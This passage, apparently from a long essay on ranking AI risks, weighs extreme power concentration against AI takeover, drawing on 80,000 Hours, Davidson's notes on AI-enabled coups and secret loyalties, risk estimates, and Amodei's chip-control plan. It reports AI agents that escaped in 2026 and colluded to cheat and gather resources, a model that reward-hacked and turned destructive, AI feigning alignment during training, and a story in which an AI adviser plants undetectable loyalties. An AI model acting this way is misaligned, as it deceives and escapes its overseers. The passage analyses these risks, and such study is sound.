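| Scale | About 10% chance within 100 years | About 0.3% chance over roughly a century | Potentially very large; no overall probability |
| Neglectedness | Around 300 people; $50 million in 2020 | Nobody full-time; $10–100 million a year on related work | A few dozen people; one public grant round of $4 million |
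| Solvability | Moderately tractable | Hard | Too early to tell |
| Verdict | Highest priority | Sometimes recommended | Highest priority |

80,000 Hours calls some of the mechanisms behind power concentration "decently likely" but doesn't estimate how likely power concentration is overall. Without that estimate, readers can't check whether the problem belongs above engineered pandemics or just below AI takeover.

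The profile also gives several reasons why concentrated power would be harmful. Unchecked rulers might commit atrocities, as the Khmer Rouge did in killing about a quarter of all Cambodians. Even kind rulers might impose their present moral views forever, which would have gone badly if Victorians or Romans had been able to do it. Hadshar writes in her announcement that she is most persuaded by common sense and by her dislike of a universe with one dominant actor, and she calls this "very woolly". Most people would share the intuition, but it doesn't show how bad concentrated power is compared with extinction, and anyone ranking the two has to assume an answer.

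Although 80,000 Hours gives the risk its top rating, it tells most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, because there are few jobs in the field and clumsy efforts could do harm. It recommends direct work mainly to people well placed to do it. A Coefficient Giving staff member replied to Hadshar that the risk seemed at least as great as that of AI takeover. The same person hoped to see ten times as many people usefully working on it by 2027 and invited them to apply for funding. If that many people join, the problem will become less neglected, and that alone could lower its ranking.

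### Reasons not to work on it

Concentrated power might reduce other risks from AI. A developer with no rivals would be under less pressure to skimp on safety, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help make bioweapons. 80,000 Hours answers that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce the same risks without a dictator. It adds that the struggle for power might increase those risks before anyone wins. The second point is convincing because a country that expects to lose permanently has good reason to take risks. 80,000 Hours doesn't claim to know whether the overall effect on other AI risks would be good or bad.

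People might also live comfortably under an all-powerful group. AI could make everyone rich, and rulers who were certain of keeping power would have no practical reason to censor or torture anyone. One commenter on Hadshar's announcement argues that people who owned whole galaxies would soon run out of things to want for themselves, so even slight altruism would decide how they used the rest. That may be true of most people, but those willing to seize absolute power probably aren't typical, and nobody could remove them if they turned out to be cruel.

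Attempts to prevent power grabs could backfire by suggesting the idea to ambitious people or starting a scramble for power. Closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a chief executive to seize power but might make it easier for an official. 80,000 Hours therefore prefers measures that an aspiring dictator would struggle to misuse, such as audits that look for secret loyalties.

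The work could also prove unnecessary or hopeless. AI progress might stall, or rivals might keep pace with one another, so that power stayed dispersed anyway. Or one developer might gain such a lead that nobody could resist it. If, for example, there were a 40% chance that power would stay dispersed whatever anyone did, and a 40% chance that it would become concentrated regardless, prevention could make a difference only in the remaining 20% of cases. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate these chances, although they affect solvability as much as the quality of the available remedies does.

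Another commenter complained that the profile leaves out the best remedy, a ban on superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar replied that dangerous concentrations of power might not require superintelligence, so governments might have to ban AGI too, and perhaps soon. That is a reason for the profile to discuss a wider ban rather than none. The omission matters for the ranking because a ban could reduce both of the top two risks, and people could support it without deciding which was worse. But a ban could also concentrate power, the danger the profile describes, because whoever enforced it would need the power to stop everyone else from building advanced AI and might keep that power for themselves.

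### Poverty, inequality and democracy on the current list

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed seven core problems on its website in this order: AI systems that seek power, extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, war between great powers, factory farming, global health and climate change. Gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse were among six "emerging priorities". The June version of the careers guide also recommends work on wild animal suffering, which it places between factory farming and global health.

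World poverty comes under global health, near the bottom of the list. The decline of democracy, like inequality, has no entry of its own, and appears mainly as something to resist to prevent totalitarianism. 80,000 Hours considers even the lowest entries far more pressing than most problems people usually work on.

Differences in current spending explain much of this order. The United States spends about $1.7 trillion a year on welfare, or about $42,500 for each of the roughly 40 million people there in relative poverty. All countries together spend less than $200 billion a year on development aid, or less than $250 for each of the 800 million people in extreme poverty. These per-person figures are rough, because many people above the poverty lines also benefit, but the gap helps explain why 80,000 Hours expects extra money to help more abroad.

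Spending on AI alignment and control is about $1 billion a year, a two-hundredth of the aid budget. If doubling the resources would solve the same share of either problem, an extra dollar would solve 200 times as large a share of the alignment problem as of world poverty. Poverty would have to be more than 200 times as bad for the dollar to do more good there. If poverty is easier to reduce, that could cancel much of the difference in spending. 80,000 Hours says doubling resources might reduce an easy problem by 10% to 100% and a hard one by only 1%.

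This rule can also move AI down. In 2016, 80,000 Hours considered AI risk over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. Its current guide suggests that work on AI is plausibly about 100 times more effective than the best work on global health. Both ratios are rough, but one would expect a fall after a large increase in spending on AI safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that if everyone followed its advice, it would need a completely different list.

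### What the neglectedness criterion misses

This method ranks causes lower when many people already support them, even where that support makes further effort more useful. If a law needs a majority and 45% of legislators already favour a wealth tax, persuading another 6% may pass it, while persuading 6% to favour a policy with no other supporters achieves nothing yet. The usual assumption of diminishing returns fails in such cases. It works better for charities that deliver medicine than for campaigns to change who has power, and reducing inequality and preventing democratic decline both depend heavily on such campaigns.

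David Althaus, who has studied the long-term risks from malevolent leaders, says people can also end up "going all out on neglectedness", because neglected subjects are often more interesting and appeal to those who enjoy disagreeing with the majority. He thinks he made this mistake himself by spending too much time on subjects such as creating universes in laboratories.

A problem's neglectedness also depends on how narrowly one defines it. Hadshar's profile acknowledges that governments, courts, universities and charities do a great deal to limit concentrated power, but 80,000 Hours counts only work aimed at extreme concentration through AI, so the problem looks almost untouched. Inequality might look neglected too if it were defined as narrowly. Governments spend trillions on welfare, but probably few people work specifically on stopping AI from making inequality permanent. Inequality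 is therefore absent from the list partly because of how 80,000 Hours divides up problems.

Since April 2025, 80,000 Hours has focused on the transition to AGI and no longer actively investigates unrelated problems. It warns that its views on those problems may become outdated, so readers who use its work to compare AI with global health are comparing recent research with older research.

80,000 Hours also says that factory farming and global health would rise in its ranking if it gave up its view of AGI, its concern for future generations, its focus on catastrophes and its willingness to bet on uncertain work. If it also stopped counting animals, global health might come first. But if it counted only people alive today and still expected AGI by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay at the top, because they could kill or disempower those people too. For anyone who cares mainly about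 the present, the ranking therefore depends more on how soon powerful AI arrives and how dangerous it is than on the value of distant generations.

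## Whether a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover

80,000 Hours ranks AI takeover and extreme power concentration almost equally, but hasn't worked out which would be worse. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very powerful AI, took up that question in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (January 2025, revised in May). It compares a world where an AI has seized control with one where a person has used AI to seize it.

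Davidson ends up "leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover". Forethought calls the piece a rough research note shared for feedback, and warns that it has less confidence in the methods and conclusions.

### Why an AI might be the better ruler

Davidson first argues that people in general fall far short of their own moral standards, while the chatbots of early 2025 were patient, honest and kind. He attributes the difference to rewards. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness. Developers reward AI systems for appearing kind and helpful, and they can monitor a system's behaviour during training far more closely than any society can monitor its members. But Davidson accepts that once AI systems are better than people at most things, developers may increasingly reward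 them for seeming to have done a good job when they haven't.

But the comparison has to be between the kind of person who would seize the world and the kind of AI that would, since the average person doesn't overthrow governments. Davidson expects such a person to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others, and possibly to be sadistic or want revenge. He thinks an AI is less likely to be cruel, because developers will try not to encourage cruelty and an AI with strange aims would have no particular reason to want anyone to suffer. He acknowledges that some selfish people behave badly mainly because they benefit from it, and that a ruler with no rivals might not benefit.

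An AI takeover would also suggest that the AI's developers failed to align it, which is a reason to expect its aims to be bad. Davidson thinks they might have failed only partly, giving the AI fairly good aims but not making it unwilling to grab power in pursuit of them.

Davidson also gives considerable weight to competence. An AI able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely to blunder into a disastrous war of threats or mishandle a newly invented weapon. This advantage seems smaller than he suggests because, as he acknowledges, a human ruler could ask an equally capable AI for advice, though the ruler might not listen.

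The description of AI systems as kind is the part of the argument that has aged worst. Davidson anticipated this problem, because he expected developers to train future systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, where a program scores the result. This rewards an AI for making steady progress, solving hard problems and leaving out anything the task doesn't require, but not for being kind. An AI with those drives might fill the future with activity that nobody values. Some training in good behaviour would remain, so Davidson still expected such an AI to create a lot of value, even if it wasted much of what it controlled. He suggested training software agents in simulated companies, with colleagues and customers, and sometimes grading how they treated people.

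Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describe how the AI agents that got loose in the summer of 2026 worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They aren't neutral observers, because their post marks the anniversary of a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Still, this behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI systems are simply nicer than people. It looks more like what Davidson feared from automated training, since the agents seem to have been single-minded about their tasks rather than cruel.

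### Why the better group can produce the worse ruler

Even if AI systems behave better than people on average, the ones that seize power may be worse than the people who would do so. Suppose, as an illustration, that values can be scored on a single scale, with higher scores being better. Scores for each group follow a bell curve, and any person or AI system that scores below −1 would seize power given the chance. People average 0, with a standard deviation of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 2 because nobody knows much about what future systems will want.

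For a bell curve with average μ and spread σ, the average of everyone below the line is

μ − σ × φ(z) ÷ Φ(z), where z = (line − μ) ÷ σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. The line is one standard deviation below the average for both groups, so z is −1 and the ratio is 0.242 ÷ 0.159, or about 1.53.

| Group | Average | Spread | Share that would seize power | Average of those that would |
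|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 2 | 16% | −2.1 |
| People, if they vary more | 0 | 2 | 31% | −2.3 |

With the original figures, an AI ruler is worse than a human one, although AI systems are better in general. AI systems vary more, so more of them fall at the terrible end, which is the only part that matters. But this result is fragile, because if people vary as much as AI systems do, the average human ruler scores −2.3 and is again the worse of the two. Davidson drew a similar graph in which the AI was worse, then added that human morals also vary enormously and that the worst people might be very bad.

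He also thinks it is wrong to picture the choice as a line on a scale of values. Someone who wants to end poverty and judges actions only by their results has a reason to take over the world, just as a sadist does. Respect for the law and for other people's freedom stops most people. The equivalent in an AI is largely corrigibility, meaning a willingness to let humans correct it or switch it off. So when an AI seizes power, that shows its restraint failed, which is only indirect evidence that it wants bad things.

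The example can be changed to fit this. Give every person and AI system one score for restraint and another for values, and suppose that the 16% with the least restraint seize power. How bad their values are then depends on the correlation between the two scores, r:

average values of those that seize power = μ − r × σ × 1.53

If r is 1, this model is the same as the earlier one. If r is 0.3, human rulers average about −0.5 and AI rulers about 0.1, so AI rulers are better. Human rulers are better when r is above about 0.66.

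Nobody has measured this correlation, and it needn't be the same for people and AI. The dark triad suggests that a lack of restraint and a lack of concern for others often go together in people, which supports Davidson's case. For AI, one faulty training method might produce both failures, which would weaken his case. Davidson thinks there may be obstacles to making an AI accept correction that don't apply to giving it good values. If he's wrong, the original graph is closer to the truth.

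### Whether anything people value would survive

Davidson also posted the note, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, on LessWrong, a forum where people have debated AI risk for many years. The main objection there was that an AI ruler is much more likely to cause human extinction. Once people have enough to eat, most of what they want involves other people, such as love, admiration or submission. A tyrant who wants to be worshipped therefore has to keep some people alive, while an AI with the wrong aims may have no use for anyone.

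In the summary of his January version, Davidson conceded that an AI might have alien values and do nothing worthwhile with its power, and that this was less likely for a person. He left that sentence out of the revised summary. Elsewhere in the note, he says he doesn't believe AI will care about alien things, because the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI learn.

The objector pointed out that neural networks trained by reward often learn a different goal from the one their trainers intended. One that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter replied that this shows an AI may not learn the goal we give it, but not that its goal will be incomprehensible, since a ruler is an ordinary human concept. The objector accepted the criticism and said it was only an intuition that more complex systems would learn stranger goals.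 The reply is not very reassuring, though, because an AI could have an easily understood goal and still have no reason to keep people alive.

Other commenters doubted that a human ruler would be much safer than an AI. Most conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so their occasional kindness is weak evidence of how a ruler who needed nobody would behave. Hitler protected his inner circle, but if he could have replaced anyone with AI, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. AI companions might also be funnier and more attractive than humans, so even a ruler who craved company could do without people.

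The objection still seems right about total extinction, since very few people have wanted to be the last human alive. But it is a much weaker reason to expect any particular person to survive, because a ruler who wants courtiers needs only a few thousand people, and the other eight billion could die.

Several people thought a human takeover would at least be easier to recover from. A human ruler can die or have a change of heart, and if people survive, they may eventually build something better. But the ruler would probably ask AI how to stay in power, and it might offer a way to live forever. This strengthens Bryan Caplan's fear that medicine might keep a dictator alive.

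One commenter argued that even a terrible ruler would do mostly local damage, because dictators tend to care about what they can see. If humanity spread to other galaxies, most people might live beyond the dictator's reach. Someone else asked why a power-hungry person would leave those galaxies to anyone else, and noted that many people have ugly opinions about how strangers should live.

Cruelty is the best reason to fear a human ruler more than an AI. As one commenter wrote, people have hurt each other for religion, revenge, sexual pleasure and to preserve tradition, and have found philosophical excuses for doing so. Making people suffer doesn't help with most aims, so an AI would be unlikely to do it deliberately unless someone trained it to. So although a human ruler seems less likely than an AI to end humanity, they seem more likely to create a world worse than extinction. Someone who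 thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most could reasonably side with Davidson even after accepting the main objection.

### How much depends on the difficulty of alignment

Davidson's critics agreed with him more than their tone suggested, at least about a world where alignment is easy. In that world, an AI that takes over will probably have fairly good values, and may well be better than a power-hungry person. If alignment is hard, an AI that takes over could have almost any goal.

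In the hard case, an AI's good behaviour during training is very weak evidence of its goals. Whatever those goals were, a sufficiently capable AI would behave perfectly while its developers were watching so that it could act on them later. Davidson's side asked for evidence that a system such as Anthropic's Claude would turn nasty if someone tricked it into believing it ruled the world. Nobody produced any, and one sceptic conceded that the Claude of that time would probably keep playing its kindly role. The sceptic was worried about later systems, which will be harder to understand.

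A takeover is also evidence about whether alignment is easy or hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two are equally likely. An AI ruler would preserve 60% of what people value if alignment is easy and nothing if it's hard, while a human ruler would preserve 30% either way. Both kinds of ruler would then preserve 30% on average. But AI takeovers should be more common where alignment is hard. If AI takes over in 10% of the worlds where alignment is easy and 40% of those where it's hard, only a fifth of AI takeovers happen where it's easy, and the average AI ruler preserves 12%.

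Davidson agrees that an AI takeover is evidence of failed alignment, but disagrees with his critics about how strong that evidence is. One commenter who read his note closely thought, with a lot of uncertainty, that its arguments actually favoured the human ruler. That seems the more natural reading, particularly now that developers rely so heavily on the automated training Davidson worried about. A human takeover is probably less bad on average, but the case for this isn't strong enough to justify welcoming one.

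### One ruler, a few, or many

Some researchers find the comparison unhelpful. Rose Hadshar's announcement, *New 80k problem profile*, lists two complaints she has heard. One is that most takeovers would involve both a person and an AI seeking power, so nobody could tell a human takeover from an AI takeover at the time. The other is that humanity would lose most of the value of the future in either case. If that's true, it hardly matters which takeover would lose slightly more of it, and people should work on whichever they can do most to prevent.

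Whether a human takeover would lose most of the future's value may depend on how many people share power. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the best number of powerholders for reaching a nearly ideal future is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen people do. When more kinds of values are represented, people can strike bargains in which each side gives up what it cares about less. They may also think better about what is worth wanting. But having more powerholders also means more conflict and more trouble agreeing. The estimate deliberately ignores other objections to concentrated power, including that it's unfair.

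*On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) puts more emphasis on the danger of conflict. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) Many superintelligent agents with different goals might fight wars, take revenge, or threaten to torture one another's people and carry out the threats. Dickens also points out that freedom protects only those who can claim it, so giving every person an AI assistant wouldn't help factory-farmed chickens, or conscious software if anyone creates it. A world that avoids both kinds of takeover could therefore still go badly for most of the beings in it.

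### How a small group could seize a country

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a human takeover might happen. They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. They think a very small group or a single person could use such AI to overthrow even an established democracy. The people most likely to try are the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officers. Three features of advanced AI make a coup easier.

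**Singular loyalty.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials, who may refuse an order, with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. The danger is greatest in the armed forces, which might rush to adopt autonomous weapons because a rival country is adopting them. A leader who took power in a coup could even replace the supporters who helped.

The head of an AI company could order the company's AI workers to make each new generation of systems secretly loyal to one person, continuing until the army bought some of them. Researchers have already built small "sleeper agents" that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act. Inspectors would struggle to find such a loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

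A few company executives or officials might keep the best AI for themselves, perhaps citing security. They could then have millions of AI systems working on weapons and strategy, with no human employees who might warn anyone. Their advantage could grow quickly once AI was better than people at AI research.

Davidson's LessWrong post on the report *AI-enabled coups* includes a short story about how these features could combine. In 2030 the US government puts all its advanced AI work under one man, Nathan Reeves. He replaces the project's researchers with AI that obeys only him. His private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and outside testers can't detect the change. The armed forces buy the systems. When the president threatens to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

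The story depends on the government giving one person control of the only leading project, and on every inspection failing, so defences are needed at both points. Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to check their systems for secret loyalties, write and enforce rules against misuse, and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier, so that a single disloyal company can't control everything.

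In the post, Davidson calls the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected". His main argument is that the two threats are similar. A disloyal AI and an ambitious executive could seize power in the same ways, through military systems, hacking or hidden loyalties in later generations of AI. Many of the same precautions would stop both. Someone who wanted to control the whole world might well begin with a coup in the country that led in AI, then use that country's advantage over everyone else.

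The similarity shows that a human takeover is possible if an AI takeover is, but not that it's equally likely. However, Davidson says the case for more work on human takeover would be strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, because so few people are working on it. Suppose that the two are equally likely and respond equally well to effort, and that one person works on human takeover for every twenty on AI takeover. If a human takeover is a tenth as bad, one more person would do twice as much good working on it as on AI takeover.

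### Whether a coup would prevent an AI takeover

A commenter on the post objected that this calculation treats the two risks as separate. A human takeover might prevent an AI takeover if it ended the race to build more powerful AI. Suppose it did, and that a human takeover would lose 10% of the value of the future while an AI takeover would lose all of it. Anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should then favor a human takeover, and working to stop coups would do harm.

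Another participant replied that coups would mostly replace good futures rather than AI takeovers. To stage a coup, the leader has to trust AI with enough power to defeat everyone else. Most people would oppose the coup, so they couldn't be used to keep the AI in check. If the AI then hands power to the leader, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 30% overall but only 5% in the futures where such a coup succeeds. The coup then destroys 10% of the future's value and prevents an expected loss of at most 5%.

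The participants didn't settle how far a successful coup would lower the remaining danger. If two countries were in a close race, a coup in one of them wouldn't end it. A misaligned AI might also help with the coup and leave the human leader in place for a while because a human representative was useful in foreign affairs. People would mistake that for a human takeover until the AI no longer needed the leader.

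The exchange is most useful for judging particular precautions. Checking AI systems for secret loyalties should reduce both risks, because the check might also reveal an AI loyal only to itself. Preventing coups could also weaken the incentive to race to develop AI, since people compete harder when the winner might rule everyone else. The benefits of other measures are less clear. One commenter warned that politicians who took the threat of a coup seriously might put their allies in charge of the AI laboratories.

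Sharing AI widely also has mixed effects. It removes the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, but if attack is easier than defence, it gives dangerous people the means to kill on a huge scale. Dickens describes a gradual version in which developers would give everyone an AI assistant, then make a slightly better one and give everyone that too before going further. No improvement would be large enough for its owner to defeat all the existing systems combined, so a company that kept the latest system for itself would lose the resulting fight.

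Dickens gives this approach perhaps a 1% to 10% chance of avoiding the problem that whoever builds superintelligence may refuse to share it. The steps stay small only if nobody rushes ahead, and ensuring that would take a binding international agreement, monitoring of AI chips and perhaps a way to shut down data centres remotely. Dickens would therefore rather use such an agreement to stop dangerous AI development altogether, which seems no harder to achieve.

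### The 23% estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter and on LessWrong in November 2026, gives a much more specific estimate of the likelihood of a human takeover. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so AI reliably does what those in control of it intend. nonplus gives wide ranges around the figures, which combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates.

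Heads of government account for most of this risk. nonplus considers two routes the likeliest: an autocratic state could pull ahead of democratic ones in AI, or an elected leader could join forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader total about 8%, because the company would have to overcome its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

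In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues thought that leaders of AI projects were the most likely people to give AI a secret loyalty. That can still be true if nonplus is right, since a secret loyalty is only one way to seize power, and a president who already commands the army may not need one. But nonplus's view suggests that giving governments more control over AI companies could remove a smaller danger while adding to a larger one.

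The 23% is more than 70 times the 0.3% that 80,000 Hours published for stable totalitarianism in 2024. The estimates come from different people, and much of the gap comes from their assumptions, since nonplus assumes a superintelligence that follows instructions. Stephen Clare's 0.3% would rise to 5% if his calculation also took it as certain that technology makes permanent rule possible and that someone attempts it.

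The remaining difference is a factor of four to five. Some of it must come from nonplus considering a broader outcome than Clare, who counted only totalitarian rule. The rest may be real disagreement about how well other countries and institutions would resist, and neither writer has much evidence about that.

*Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* is far more pessimistic, giving more than a 50% chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. It argues that AI will displace people faster than public awareness, new laws and democratic pressure can respond. In its simulation, the time to intervene runs out in about 2027, but that date depends on the assumed speed of displacement, and the author expects to be wrong in some specific ways.

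Nonplus's 23% isn't directly comparable with published estimates for AI, because it leaves out the futures where alignment fails and they include them. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has suggested a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, though he has also put the existential threat above 50%. An Anthropic safety researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gave a figure of more than 10% within ten years.

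In an example with invented figures, superintelligence arrives in 90 of 100 possible futures, and people solve alignment in 45 of those. A small group takes control in 23% of the 45 futures with alignment solved, or about 10. AI takes over in 40% of the other 45, or 18. AI takeovers are then nearly twice as common as the human takeovers nonplus describes, even though the overall chance of an AI takeover is only 18%, because the 23% applies only to futures where alignment is solved.

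Multiplying nonplus's figure by the chance that both assumptions hold gives an overall chance of human takeover. The result is about 10% if that chance is 45%, and 4.6% if it is 20%. Neither result includes any future in which a leader stages a coup with unaligned AI. The leader might keep power, or might later discover that the AI had been using the coup for its own ends.

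## Authoritarian rivals weighed against loss of control of AI

According to nonplus, an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI is one of the two most likely ways for a few people to end up controlling the future. People who fear this have a reason to want democracies to build advanced AI as fast as they can, while those who fear an AI takeover more have a reason to want everyone to slow down, because haste leaves less time to check whether the systems are safe. Governments have to choose between these policies or find a way to avoid the choice, so the ranking of the threats matters more in this comparison than in any other.

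### Competition and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, described the two positions in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a 2021 post on his blog Cold Takes. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from building very powerful AI too quickly or carelessly. In the "competition" frame, the most important factor is who builds it first, because that government or company will make many of the decisions that follow. People in the caution camp want more trust between the great powers and less money for AI research. Those in the competition camp often want faster research at home and a tougher foreign policy, so each camp tends to think the other is making things worse.

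Karnofsky thought the worst outcome was misaligned AI that pushes humans aside. The next worst was a world where rival powers, all with advanced AI, struggle to outgrow or defeat one another, which might end with one person in permanent control. He thought it would be better if these powers negotiated in advance, and best if they put off every irreversible step until people had decided together what future they wanted. In this account, the permanent dictator emerges from rivalry, so a race to prevent a dictatorship could cause one.

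He took both frames seriously but worried that people would overrate competition. Beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a mistake that would hurt everyone, people are too sure who the good guys are, and speeding up a favoured company can be lucrative. These are good reasons to suspect bias, but we can't judge from them how dangerous an authoritarian rival would be.

How the two threats compare depends largely on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. He also pointed out that someone who mainly fears misaligned AI might still want one country to hurry, so that it gains a long lead and then has time to be careful.

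### Amodei's plan for a lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has tried to turn that last idea into a policy. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million geniuses appears in about 2027. Each is more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, and they all think and act much faster than everyone else. He lists five things a national security adviser should worry about:

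1. The country might have hostile aims of its own and be able to dominate the world.
2. Terrorists might use some of the geniuses to cause far more destruction.
3. A dictator or a company might control the country and use it to seize power.
4. Even if it were peaceful, it might cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth.
5. The speed of change might destabilise society in other ways.

Amodei lists an AI takeover first, a human takeover third and inequality fourth, but he doesn't say that the order is a ranking.

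On the first danger, he expects training to produce many strange behaviours, a few of which may be persistent and destructive. He disagrees both with people who think AI will just do what its developers train it to do and with those who think training will inevitably make it seek power. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told a Claude model not to cheat, but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. After it cheated, it began to behave destructively in other ways, as though it had concluded that it was a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling the model that cheating was welcome because it would help them find flaws in the tasks.

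The problem was easy to fix once understood. Amodei worries that training contains many such traps, some of which developers will notice only after AI is more capable than people. This is a strong argument for caution, since finding the traps takes time.

He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize power, because China combines advanced AI with autocratic rule and mass surveillance. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second, other non-democratic countries with large data centres third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth. The Decoder lists the four tools of repression he fears most: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over years, and AI advice on strategy. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

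Amodei accepts that building AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of authoritarian states. He thinks a halt or a large slowdown is unrealistic because those states would carry on. He proposes slowing them down by denying them advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Democracies would then have a lead of a few years and could use some of that time to make AI safer.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei also proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and withhold them from adversaries. Other countries could join if they accepted its standards, including safeguards against repression. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He also wants independent experts to test the most capable models and governments to have the power to block dangerous ones.

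The plan works only if the leaders use their lead to work on safety. Suppose chip controls put China two years behind, but the second-best American laboratory is only three months behind the best. The best laboratory then has only three months for extra care before a domestic competitor overtakes it. Amodei's answer is a law that binds all the American companies, and without it the chip controls do little for safety.

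### The statement against Anthropic

Many people think Anthropic should not be trying to lead at all. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories complain that the company is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite its own warnings that such AI might put too much power in a few hands or get out of control. They call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of trying to amass power in the name of the greater good. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

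The Center for AI Safety also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, lobbying to weaken safety bills, and dropping its promises to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). Two months earlier, when a departing researcher accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, the company replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, as City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports. Both sides could be right, because the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index gave Anthropic the highest grade of nine companies, but that grade was only a C+, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

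The statement's signatories disagree about whether to slow AI down. They include the leaders of PauseAI, who want to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. They all distrust anyone who claims that their own victory would make the world safer. That claim is the weakest part of the competition frame, and Amodei partly agrees, since he lists AI companies among the actors who might seize power.

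The signatories don't say what would happen if Anthropic stopped. If its competitors would reach the same point a month later, its withdrawal would achieve little and remove the company with the best safety grade. If its presence makes the others hurry, its withdrawal might slow the whole industry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle of this kind, in which weaker safety commitments speed up development and the faster race encourages companies to weaken them further. Nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

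### What AI has done for authoritarian rule so far

The case for competition also assumes that AI makes dictatorships stronger. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) combined government purchasing records with news reports of protests and found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their area.

Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because officials buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not what local officials have already bought. Weather that usually brought people onto the streets led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology.

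They also found that the companies with these contracts later developed more software, for private customers as well as for the state, and became more likely to export their products. This is some evidence against Bryan Caplan's argument that closed regimes eventually fall behind technologically. At least in this industry, spending on repression funded innovation that made repression more effective.

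The study relies on reported protests, so if the places that bought more cameras also censored more news, censorship could explain some of the apparent fall in unrest. The study also doesn't show that the government would have been in danger without AI. Surveillance didn't prevent the protests against COVID restrictions that spread to many Chinese cities in November 2022. The government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks, though police used surveillance to track down some of the protesters afterwards.

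The same economists later found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition AI from China, especially in years when they faced unrest. In 2023 Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that at least 21 countries had laws requiring or encouraging online platforms to use machine learning to remove speech the authorities disliked. So AI already helps governments control people in many countries besides China.

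AI's effect is harder to see in counts of dictatorships. V-Dem counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024, and 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. Freedom House found that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row. That decline began in 2006, well before facial recognition was good enough to monitor a city, so AI can't have started it. Neither organisation measures how much AI has contributed since then.

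All this evidence is about rulers who control their own people. The fear behind an AI race is that one of these rulers will use AI to dominate other countries, which would require a large military or economic lead. No country has yet gained such a lead from AI, so arguments about this danger still rest on forecasts such as Amodei's.

### Fear of losing control in China

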